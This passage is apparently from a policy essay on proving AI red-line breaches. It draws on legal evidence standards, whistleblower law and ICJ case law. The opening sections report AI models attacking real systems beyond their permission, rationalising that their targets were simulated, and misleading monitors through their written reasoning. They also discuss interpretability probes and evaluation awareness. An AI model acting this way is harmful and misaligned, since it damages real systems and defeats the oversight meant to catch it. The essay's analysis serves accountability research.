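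It is tempting to conclude that the model simply didn't care whether its targets were real. Another version of the experiment counts against this. When staff inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it went looking for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 apparently carried on while it had room for doubt and mostly stopped when it had none. That looks more like recklessness than an intention to harm real people. (In AISI's replays of a different attack, plain information about the victim did not stop the same model, so nobody should count on this restraint.)

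In the replays, Opus 4.7's conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed how often it contacted the real site (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

In July, Anthropic praised the internal research model for recognising a real company and stopping by itself, and cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better. When staff later reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but the original outcome was probably lucky.

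Like AISI's replays, these began with a model already on its way to doing harm. Anthropic showed how much this matters by reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope for its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The replays also relied on another Claude model to simulate the internet's responses, which may not have been convincing.

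### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the remaining method, is the only one that might reveal a belief the model neither wrote down nor acted on. Anthropic used two tools to read Mythos 5's activations.

A *natural language autoencoder* learns to compress a set of activations into a paragraph of English and then rebuild the activations from that paragraph. The paragraph may read fluently and be good enough to rebuild the activations fairly well, yet still contain false details.

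The *template lens* is simpler. It compares an activation with the average activation just before a particular word in a large collection of text, and produces a score for that word without an explanatory sentence. A high score for "perhaps" means that the model's internal state resembles the states that usually precede "perhaps".

Both tools gave some sign of hidden doubt. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens showed raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text. For 44 (19%) of 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation, an autoencoder explanation indicated that something was real. For 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, the explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising.

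Anthropic called these results inconclusive by themselves and only "weakly suggestive", which seems right. The template lens found hedging about 1.4 times as often as in the comparison text. If that figure were a likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the model had doubts than if it had none), someone who thought it 50% likely that the model had doubts would move to only 59%.

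The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder indicates "real" when the target is simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One explanation mentioned that a "real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which could mean a page on the actual internet or just a page that worked properly. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports of rationalising also have an innocent reading. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that text.

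### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges assessing a new scientific method to consider whether the method can be tested and has been, its error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges need not apply every factor. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

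The two tools do best on testing, because researchers can train a model to hold a known secret and see whether a tool finds it. Anthropic also ran some checks. For the internal research model, it found signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers where the model wrote that it would stop for a real target but then carried on. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

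These tools do worst on error rate. Nobody has published how often they falsely report a hidden belief in a case like this one, and research on a related tool gives reason for caution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, to language models with random weights. An automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A method can evidently produce convincing explanations when the model has learned nothing, so a court should ask for results on cases known to involve no hidden belief.

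Outsiders would find it hard to peer-review this evidence. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can reread it, but only someone with access to the model can repeat the readings of its activations. Standards differ even within the company. In this inquiry, Anthropic counted a sign of rationalising if it appeared in at least three of five attempts and ran to at least ten tokens (roughly, words). The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, for the later Mythos 5.2, a judge model used a scale of 1 to 10 to score internal evidence that the model knew it was being tested. Scores of 6 or more required a link to a concrete choice. That requirement is sensible, but cheema found it unclear how common this awareness was and how much it had changed what the model did.

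Interpretability tools are also not generally accepted as proof of what a model believes, though many researchers use them to look for leads. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they placed more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary took comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would stop a party from submitting a paragraph written by an autoencoder without anyone to defend its reliability. It could also apply to the 79% and 1% figures, since models produced or classified the judgements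 behind both. Neither rule would bind an international body, and such bodies tend to admit most evidence and argue about its weight, but they would need to answer the same questions about reliability.

### What a finding could rest on

The transcripts and outside records are enough to prove that Mythos 5 attacked real systems. Its own words at action 81, the copies' judgement of the evidence, and the replays would probably also prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it disregarded signs of real harm. A finding that it knew its targets were real would probably fail, since it mostly stopped when the evidence left no doubt. The evidence clearly shows that Opus 4.7 knew its target was real, so the dispute there would be about permission.

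Interpretability evidence can corroborate such findings but can't yet support one alone. A deciding body could check a finding by removing the interpretability readings and asking whether the remaining evidence still supports it. The four methods overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources. The model's answers to questions and its written reasoning are both its own account, and an autoencoder's output may partly paraphrase that account. I would give the replays the most weight as evidence of intent because they measure conduct, although Anthropic ranks them lower.

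The developer's state of mind may be easier to prove than the model's. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way. Staff found the other version more usable and released it, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now says that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. If a red line required developers to take reasonable care, that decision would be the central fact, and internal documents and the people involved would provide the proof.

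## Whistleblowers and internal documents from AI companies

Outsiders usually see a company's internal documents only if an employee discloses them or an authority demands them. In the autumn of 2026, employees of AI companies resigned publicly and American regulators demanded files and testimony. The resignations got more attention but contained little evidence that could prove a breach.

### Two resignations

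Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on X on 8 September, writing that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was "acting responsibly". The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune ran that story under a headline about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". But according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the three years included his time at OpenAI, and he had been at Anthropic for four months, which isn't long to learn how a company makes decisions.

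Whether the companies act responsibly is a matter of opinion, and the facts Coxon reported firsthand were more modest. He told Mills that models routinely notice when someone is testing them, which AISI's measurements support. He also said that he feared future pressure to cut corners, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. The latter may be his most useful statement for a body considering a breach finding, because it favours the company he was criticising. His warning did not rest on any document that others could check.

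The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate is expert opinion, but the lack of a plan is a fact that Hubinger is well placed to know. The admission is also harder to explain as marketing than the estimate is, since sceptics often dismiss talk of extinction as a way to make AI products seem powerful.

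David Robinson had better access to the kind of facts needed for a finding. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the published rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic explaining his resignation, in which he argued that OpenAI was sprinting between launches without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved a launch that same week after the model failed its safety tests.

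Robinson's criticism of the culture is a judgement, and neither news report mentions him accusing OpenAI of breaking its rules at a particular launch. But he could probably tell an investigator which tests staff had finished when they signed a safety report, and OpenAI's dated drafts of the report would show whether he was right.

Some insider claims require little trust in the insider because company records can confirm or refute them. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. The team got only about 1–2%, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. Anyone with the usage records could check that figure.

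### Documents that regulators demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand such records. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

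These demands matter because of the material companies must hand over, not because they are evidence of wrongdoing. A company normally has to certify under oath that it has provided everything requested, and executives who lie in their testimony risk prosecution. Investigators can then compare a public safety claim with what staff were writing at the time. Outsiders mostly can't check the material yet, because the FTC has to keep it confidential during the investigation. The FTC is also asking whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, which is a different question from whether a model crossed a red line.

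California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by *knowingly* developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Internal documents would be the natural proof that OpenAI acted knowingly. The lawsuit is only an accusation, and OpenAI can contest it.

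### The complaint under SB 53

Outsiders can sometimes accuse a company without help from insiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes their voluntary promises legally binding. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

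The Midas Project argued that once a model reached "High" risk in cybersecurity, the framework required special safeguards against it deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category and apparently released it without those safeguards.

Fortune (2026) reported a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, was more careful. It said that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, and was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. Altman's post therefore proves that OpenAI classified the model as High, but not that the model was capable enough to reach the threshold.

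OpenAI mainly argued that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

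On the Midas Project's reading, an investigator needs to prove only that the model was in the High category and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's own papers establish the first, and its records should show whether the second is true. On OpenAI's reading, the investigator must also prove long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Because this evidence is weak, the outcome would probably depend on who has the burden of proof. The complaint fails if the accuser has to prove autonomy, but might succeed if OpenAI has to prove that the model lacked it.

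OpenAI was also stricter about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It would count the model as High in cybersecurity if it could not rule out the ability, but as High in autonomy only if the model had demonstrated the ability. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity rule to autonomy, it might have had to add the safeguards even on its own reading.

Under California law, if courts can't otherwise resolve an ambiguity in a contract, they interpret it against the party that caused it, which would help the Midas Project. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and courts are wary of imposing penalties under unclear rules. Drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the framework would be better evidence of its meaning than a clarification published with the disputed model. An investigator could also ask Robinson, who helped draft the framework.

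The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding on the complaint is public. The framework does not clearly state whether both conditions had to hold. OpenAI can use that ambiguity to answer the complaint, but nobody has yet tested that answer, and the ambiguity has not cleared the company. One clarifying sentence in the framework would have removed most of the dispute.

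### How the International Court of Justice weighs witnesses

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, admits most kinds of evidence and then decides how much weight each deserves. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, it gave particular value to officials' statements acknowledging facts unfavourable to their own state. It also considered witnesses more credible if they had nothing to gain or lose. It was very cautious about government ministers' evidence, except where they conceded something or the other side did not dispute it. It did not accept witnesses' opinions about facts they did not know directly as evidence, and it gave hearsay little weight.

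David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst, testified for Nicaragua that he had seen no good evidence that the country had sent arms to rebels in El Salvador after early 1981. Under questioning, he accepted that arms had flowed before then. This admission hurt Nicaragua's case, and the Court took it into account. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety deserves weight for much the same reason.

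In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), about Uganda's military activities in Congo, the International Court of Justice preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge of the events. It was cautious about material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It gave special attention to testimony before a Ugandan judicial commission, because experienced judges had cross-examined people directly involved. Testimony before the FTC has some of the same advantages, although the agency's lawyers may later become the accusers.

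### Testing an insider's account

These rules suggest five things to check about an AI insider: access, date, motive, authenticity and independent corroboration.

| Test | Coxon | Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person have direct access to the facts? | To research at both companies, but for only four months at Anthropic | To the safety framework and 12 launch reports |
| Do records from the time exist? | He cited none | Yes, OpenAI's drafts and test results |
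| What could the person gain or lose? | He left before his Anthropic shares vested, and still holds OpenAI equity | An investigator should ask about any shares |
| Are the documents genuine? | He offered none | OpenAI published the framework and reports itself |
| Does anyone independent confirm it? | Yes for models noticing tests, but not for irresponsibility | OpenAI's incidents show that controls failed, but not that haste was the cause |

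A whistleblower's motive is a reason to check their account more carefully, but a resentful employee can still produce a genuine log. Good access doesn't settle a dispute, since people with the same access can disagree, as some inspectors did over the chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The best way to authenticate a leaked document is usually to compare it with the company's own copy, which an investigator may need legal powers to obtain.

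Investigators can easily overcount corroborating reports that share a source. Suppose an investigator thinks it 20% likely that staff switched off monitoring during a test. Two employees then separately report that this happened, and each report is four times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 50%, and a second independent report would raise it to 80%, well past the balance of probabilities. But if both employees learned of it from the same memo, the probability should stay near 50%, because they are repeating one author's claim. The second report helps to show that the memo exists and that the first employee remembered it correctly, but it can't show that the memo's author was right.

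In *Nicaragua*, the Court observed that many reports with one origin are worth no more than the original. This applies to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), in which American state attorneys general quoted a press account from "four people familiar with OpenAI's model-training practices". They said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from OpenAI's tests. The account rests on four observations if each of the four worked on the tests, but it may rest on only one if they all heard it from the same colleague. A server log, or testimony from an outside evaluator working inside the company, would add independent evidence.

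### Protections and their gaps

SB 53 prohibits AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. In a lawsuit under the act, the employee must show on the balance of probabilities that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

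SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably included Robinson but not Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected illegality to the authorities. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so someone who reported an intrusion like the Medicare one might not qualify. The law protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists or an international body.

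The EU's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the act if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. That law can do little for an employee in San Francisco whose American employer fires them.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would also cover contractors and stop companies from making staff sign away their rights, but it has not become law.

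Confidentiality terms deter whistleblowers even where protections exist. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company, but ordinary duties of confidentiality remain. In early October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), identifies them as safety researchers and quotes a reply from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, that the type of information was crucial. Until OpenAI discloses what type it was, outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting trade secrets or punishing staff for raising a warning.

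American trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Most AI red lines are not laws, so an employee who handed over logs of an agent copying itself might have no immunity unless the agent or the company had also broken a statute.

### The risk of false reports

Employers object that strong protection encourages false or malicious reports. An inquiry can be expensive even if it finds nothing, and Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs. But SB 53 requires reasonable cause for protection, and EU countries must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods.

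A tip can justify an inquiry even if it is not enough to support a finding. In August the state attorneys general relied partly on unnamed insiders, and concluded only that OpenAI "may have violated" the law. California then sought its own evidence by subpoena before it sued. If its case reaches judgment, the court can decide it on documents and sworn testimony, even if the original insiders were mistaken. By contrast, American intelligence agencies accepted an invented account of Iraqi weapons laboratories from an informant known as "Curveball" without ever questioning him themselves.

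## The International Court of Justice: Corfu Channel and the genocide cases

An accused government or company often holds most of the evidence, and insiders may never disclose it. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Corfu and the mainland, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania controlled the coast and its lookout posts but denied knowing the mines were there.

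Britain's gravest charge was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's collusion. Its main witness, the former Yugoslav naval officer Karel Kovacic, said he had seen the ships loading mines. The Court ruled that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than this evidence gave. Britain succeeded with a more modest claim, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them, and should have warned passing ships.

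### How the Court inferred what Albania knew

Britain had to prove its case. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself show that the state knew of an unlawful act there or shift the burden of proof to it. But exclusive control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, so the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence has special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion. The inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

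The concession therefore lets an accuser use more kinds of evidence, but the accuser must still prove the claim with a high level of certainty. People who cite *Corfu Channel* for the "more liberal" part sometimes overlook this requirement.

Albania's conduct and a test by naval experts persuaded the judges. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait. Its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946, and it insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. It also opened no judicial inquiry after the minefield was discovered. The Court sent the naval experts to the coast, where they ran a test at night. They concluded that Albanian lookouts at their usual posts would have seen anyone laying the mines, which would have taken more than two hours. Eleven of the sixteen judges found that Albania must have known. Judge Sergei Krylov, dissenting, objected that the Court should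 not condemn a state on probabilities.

Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the strait without Albania's consent and collected mines as evidence. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on what the sweep had found. A tribunal could likewise condemn an accuser for stealing logs from a developer's servers and still admit the logs as evidence.

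### Britain's secret naval orders

Britain also withheld evidence. Albania said the British ships had come to intimidate it, so the Court asked for the naval orders behind the voyage. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

An adverse inference treats a party's refusal to produce evidence, or its destruction of evidence, as a sign that the evidence would have hurt that party. The Court drew no such inference from Britain's refusal, saying it could not reach any conclusion from it that differed from what the actual events showed. It already knew a good deal about those events, including how the ships had positioned their guns, and had seen a telegram in which the Admiralty wondered whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves". The Court accepted that Britain was partly testing Albania's attitude but still found the passage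 lawful.

This is better read as a decision that the missing orders left no important gap in the evidence, although it is sometimes taken to mean that secrecy excuses a refusal. The refusal would have caused Britain much more difficulty if the ships' conduct had been unknown.

The Court can do little to force a state to hand over documents. Its Statute lets it ask for them and take "formal note" of a refusal, but attaches no penalty.

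### "Fully conclusive" evidence

The International Court of Justice stated its strictest standard in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), a case about the killing of Bosnian Muslims during the 1992–1995 war. Citing *Corfu Channel*, it said that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive". The judges had to be fully convinced both that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible.

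For the separate duty to prevent genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". That sounds lower than the standard for committing genocide, but the Court never explained by how much.

The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnia had not proved that Serbia committed the genocide or controlled those who did, but the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent it. The different outcomes probably had more to do with the content of the two duties than with the different wording on proof. To prove a failure to prevent, Bosnia needed to show only that Serbia was aware, or should have been aware, of a serious risk and did not do what it could. It did not need to show that Serbia wanted the killings or could certainly have stopped them.

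Intent is usually the hardest element of genocide to prove, because the law requires a purpose to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and governments rarely write that purpose down. The Court accepted in 2007 that a pattern of conduct could prove intent, but only if it could point to nothing else. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it explained that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the acts. It found that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured members of the Croat population on a scale that met the physical part of the definition. The claim failed because those forces might have been trying to drive the population out rather than destroy it. Serbia's counterclaim also failed for lack of intent.

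Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that debates about these cases conflate the standard of proof, the rule of inference, and whether intent means purpose or just knowledge. Separating these issues is useful because a judge may be certain about every killing and still doubt what they show about the state's aim, and better evidence of the killings won't resolve that doubt.

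### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

Bosnia thought the missing proof might be in the papers of the Supreme Defence Council, the body that directed the Yugoslav army. Serbia had given these papers to the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the copies available to Bosnia had some passages blacked out to keep them from public view. Bosnia asked the Court to make Serbia supply complete copies.

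The Court declined, saying that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the war crimes tribunal. It also noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions, but none appear in the judgment.

The Court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh (2007), strongly disagreed in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*. He argued that the Court should have required unedited copies and, if Serbia refused, allowed "a more liberal recourse to inference". He considered the evidence of Serbia's involvement at Srebrenica "massive and compelling" even without the unedited copies.

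His argument is strongest on the Court's failure to request the evidence. In *Corfu Channel* the Court asked for the orders and Britain refused, so the refusal was at least on the record. In 2007 the Court made no request, so Serbia never had to choose between disclosing the evidence and formally refusing. The Court also gave Bosnia little benefit from the idea that when one side has exclusive control of the evidence, inferences should be drawn more generously for the other.

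It is less clear what the judges could have inferred from the redactions. A redacted passage in the minutes of a meeting about Srebrenica might hide evidence of knowledge of the plan, but one in a discussion of army pensions probably wouldn't. The Court could have asked Serbia for an index giving the date and subject of each redacted passage, or sent an independent expert to read them. Either would have given the judges a better basis for an inference than the redactions alone.

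### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the Court found a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time in its 80-year history, ruling against Myanmar by nine votes to six (AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026)). The Gambia had accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. At hearings from 12 to 29 January 2026, the judges heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar.

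The Court did not change the wording of its standard. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, writes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that it again required "fully conclusive" evidence and tied the necessary certainty to the seriousness of the charge. He thinks this amounts in practice to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The standard still excluded some claims. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the judges were "fully convinced" of an intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population and accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. But The Gambia did not conclusively prove one of the four kinds of genocidal act it had alleged, and the judges voted 14 to one to reject a claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private people to genocide.

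In the Balkan cases the Court could use the judgments of a criminal tribunal, but in 2026 it relied mainly on UN investigators. One group, the fact-finding mission, had made its findings on the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". As EJIL: Talk! explains, the Court thought this lower standard called for some caution but judged the mission's methods rigorous and relied on its work. It also gave considerable weight to the reports of the IIMM, which gathers evidence with criminal trials in mind. So a court can use findings that a technical body made on a lower standard, provided the court checks the methods and does not simply adopt the conclusions.

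Myanmar had kept the fact-finding mission out of the country. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has a separate heading on Myanmar's non-cooperation, among the questions of proof. The factors the judges listed for inferring genocidal intent concern what Myanmar did to the Rohingya, such as its choice of villages to attack, its treatment of children, and the scale and organisation of the violence. They do not include non-cooperation. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) also reports a finding that the military burned bodies and razed sites where it had killed people. Such destruction can itself be evidence of what a state was doing, so a court need not guess what the destroyed material would have shown.

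Six judges were not persuaded. They had no doubt that serious human rights violations had occurred, but thought forced displacement or collective punishment could each reasonably explain them. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Milanovic says the dissenters would have reached this view even if they had accepted the investigators' evidence as fully proven. The judges therefore disagreed about what could be inferred from the facts.

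The majority clarified, and both groups accepted, that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the state's only intent. A government could want both to punish a group and to destroy it. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, proposes that courts ask whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Under this test, an explanation that the evidence supports does not clear the accused if it is compatible with genocidal intent.

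Critics think the majority went too far in applying the test. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Milanovic agrees in EJIL: Talk! that the Court assessed the evidence with substantially more flexibility than before, though he thinks the majority's approach was legitimate on the whole. Both observations suggest that a strictly worded standard does not guarantee strict decisions, as does the nine-to-six split among judges who all used the same wording.

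### Should graver charges need stronger proof?

The Court has never been very consistent about its standards. In *Nicaragua* it asked for "convincing evidence". In *Oil Platforms* (2003), Iran challenged American attacks on its platforms, and the United States defended them partly as a response to a mine strike on one of its warships, which it blamed on Iran. Serial numbers on other mines in the area matched Iranian stocks. The Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American argument without saying what would have been enough. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that parties knew only that graver charges needed more confidence in the evidence. James Green (2009), in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, found the same uncertainty in other cases on the use of force and argued for a consistent standard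 of clear and convincing evidence.

Supporters of the sliding scale say a finding of genocide or armed attack does unusual damage to a state, and other states may use it to justify sanctions or force. The Court also depends on governments accepting its jurisdiction, and they may stop if it rules against them on weak evidence. Very strong proof might also make a losing state more likely to comply, but the latest case offers little support for that. A week after the judgment, Myanmar's president said his government would not comply with parts of it (Outlook India's *'Inappropriate' ICJ Orders?* (2026)).

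Opponents answer that missing a grave breach is also worse. The Court can order a state to pay compensation but can't imprison anyone, so the comparison with a criminal trial is weak. States that commit grave breaches also usually have more reason to hide the evidence, and a high standard rewards them for hiding it well. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the Myanmar judgment, argued that the Court's tests were built to make findings of genocide "institutionally rare". In the Myanmar case, Judge Hilary Charlesworth invited her colleagues to reconsider the "fully conclusive" standard, but the majority kept it.

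Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a serious charge with an unlikely one. In *In re B* (2008), a British child protection case, Baroness Hale held that the seriousness of an allegation should not change the civil standard of proof. In her example, an animal seen in London's Regent's Park is more likely to be a dog than a lion if it is on a lawn where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is beside an open lion enclosure in the zoo. The danger lions pose doesn't affect either likelihood. Similarly, a tribunal should require a lot of evidence to believe that a careful company had released a self-copying agent, because that would be surprising, but less if the company had already let two such agents escape that year.

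This seems right about probability, but how sure a tribunal should be before it acts also depends on what follows from the finding. If an AI treaty copied the "fully conclusive" standard for "grave" breaches, every case would need the strictest proof, because red lines cover the gravest behaviour by design. The rules people care about most would then be harder to enforce than ordinary regulations. Drafters could keep the strict standard for the charge that a state or company intended the breach, and add a separate duty to prevent breaches, violations of which would be easier to prove.

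### When the accused holds the logs and weights

Suppose such a treaty forbids states from letting AI agents attack foreign infrastructure from their territory. A hospital network in one country fails, and its staff trace the traffic to a data centre in another. A developer there holds the agent's logs and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The accusing state would initially bear the burden of proof. As Just Security's *Proving Genocide* notes, the Court said in the Bosnian case that "the applicant must establish its case". The location of the data centre would not prove that the host government knew about the attack. A treaty could instead place the burden on developers, but a tribunal shouldn't do so on its own just because the evidence is hard to get.

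The Court has recognised some exceptions. In *Diallo* (2010), Guinea said that Congo had denied a Guinean businessman certain procedural rights. The Court reasoned that it is hard to prove that something did not happen, whereas an authority that followed its procedures can usually produce the paperwork. By the same reasoning, a developer accused of never running a required safety test can reasonably be expected to produce the test report. The Court went further in a 2022 judgment on compensation for the war in Congo, requiring Uganda to show that a given injury in Ituri, a district it had occupied, did *not* result from its failures as occupier.

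The accuser could build a circumstantial case about the attack itself from the hospital's logs, the timing of the agent's runs, cloud bills and replays on the same model. *Corfu Channel* suggests also asking how closely the accused watched the place and whether an observer would have noticed. Few governments watch data centres as closely as Albania watched its strait, so an inference that the government knew would usually be weak. The inference is stronger against a developer that claims to monitor its agents.

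Even then, a tribunal should test whether the monitoring worked, since an agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in Anthropic's inquiry. Experts could run the recorded traffic through the developer's monitor to see whether it raises an alarm, much as the naval officers tested the view from the Albanian coast.

Klamberg's two tests would help in assessing intent. A developer might say that its agent was only trying to finish a coding task. The logs may well support this, but the agent could still have broken in deliberately to finish the task. Evidence that the agent believed the hospital was a simulation would be a better defence against a charge that it knowingly harmed real people.

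Refusing to hand over logs should count more heavily against a developer than refusing to hand over weights. Logs record what happened, and the developer can usually redact personal data from them. Weights let other people run the model, and a thief could use a copy indefinitely. A developer that won't send its weights to a rival government, but will let independent experts run tests on its own premises, has given a sensible reason and a usable substitute. If it also refuses supervised tests and offers no other access, security becomes a much less convincing explanation.

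### When a missing record should count against its owner

Lawyers in private arbitration have thought harder about refused documents than the Court has. Jeremy Sharpe (2006), in *Drawing Adverse Inferences from the Non-production of Evidence*, argued that the party seeking an inference should first offer the evidence it has. The other side should have access to the missing evidence and know that it must produce it, and the inference should fit the rest of the record. For AI records, five conditions would cover most disputes:

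1. *A prior duty.* A law, a treaty or an order required the accused to keep or provide the record. A company's own retention policy is weaker support, but breaking it still calls for an explanation.
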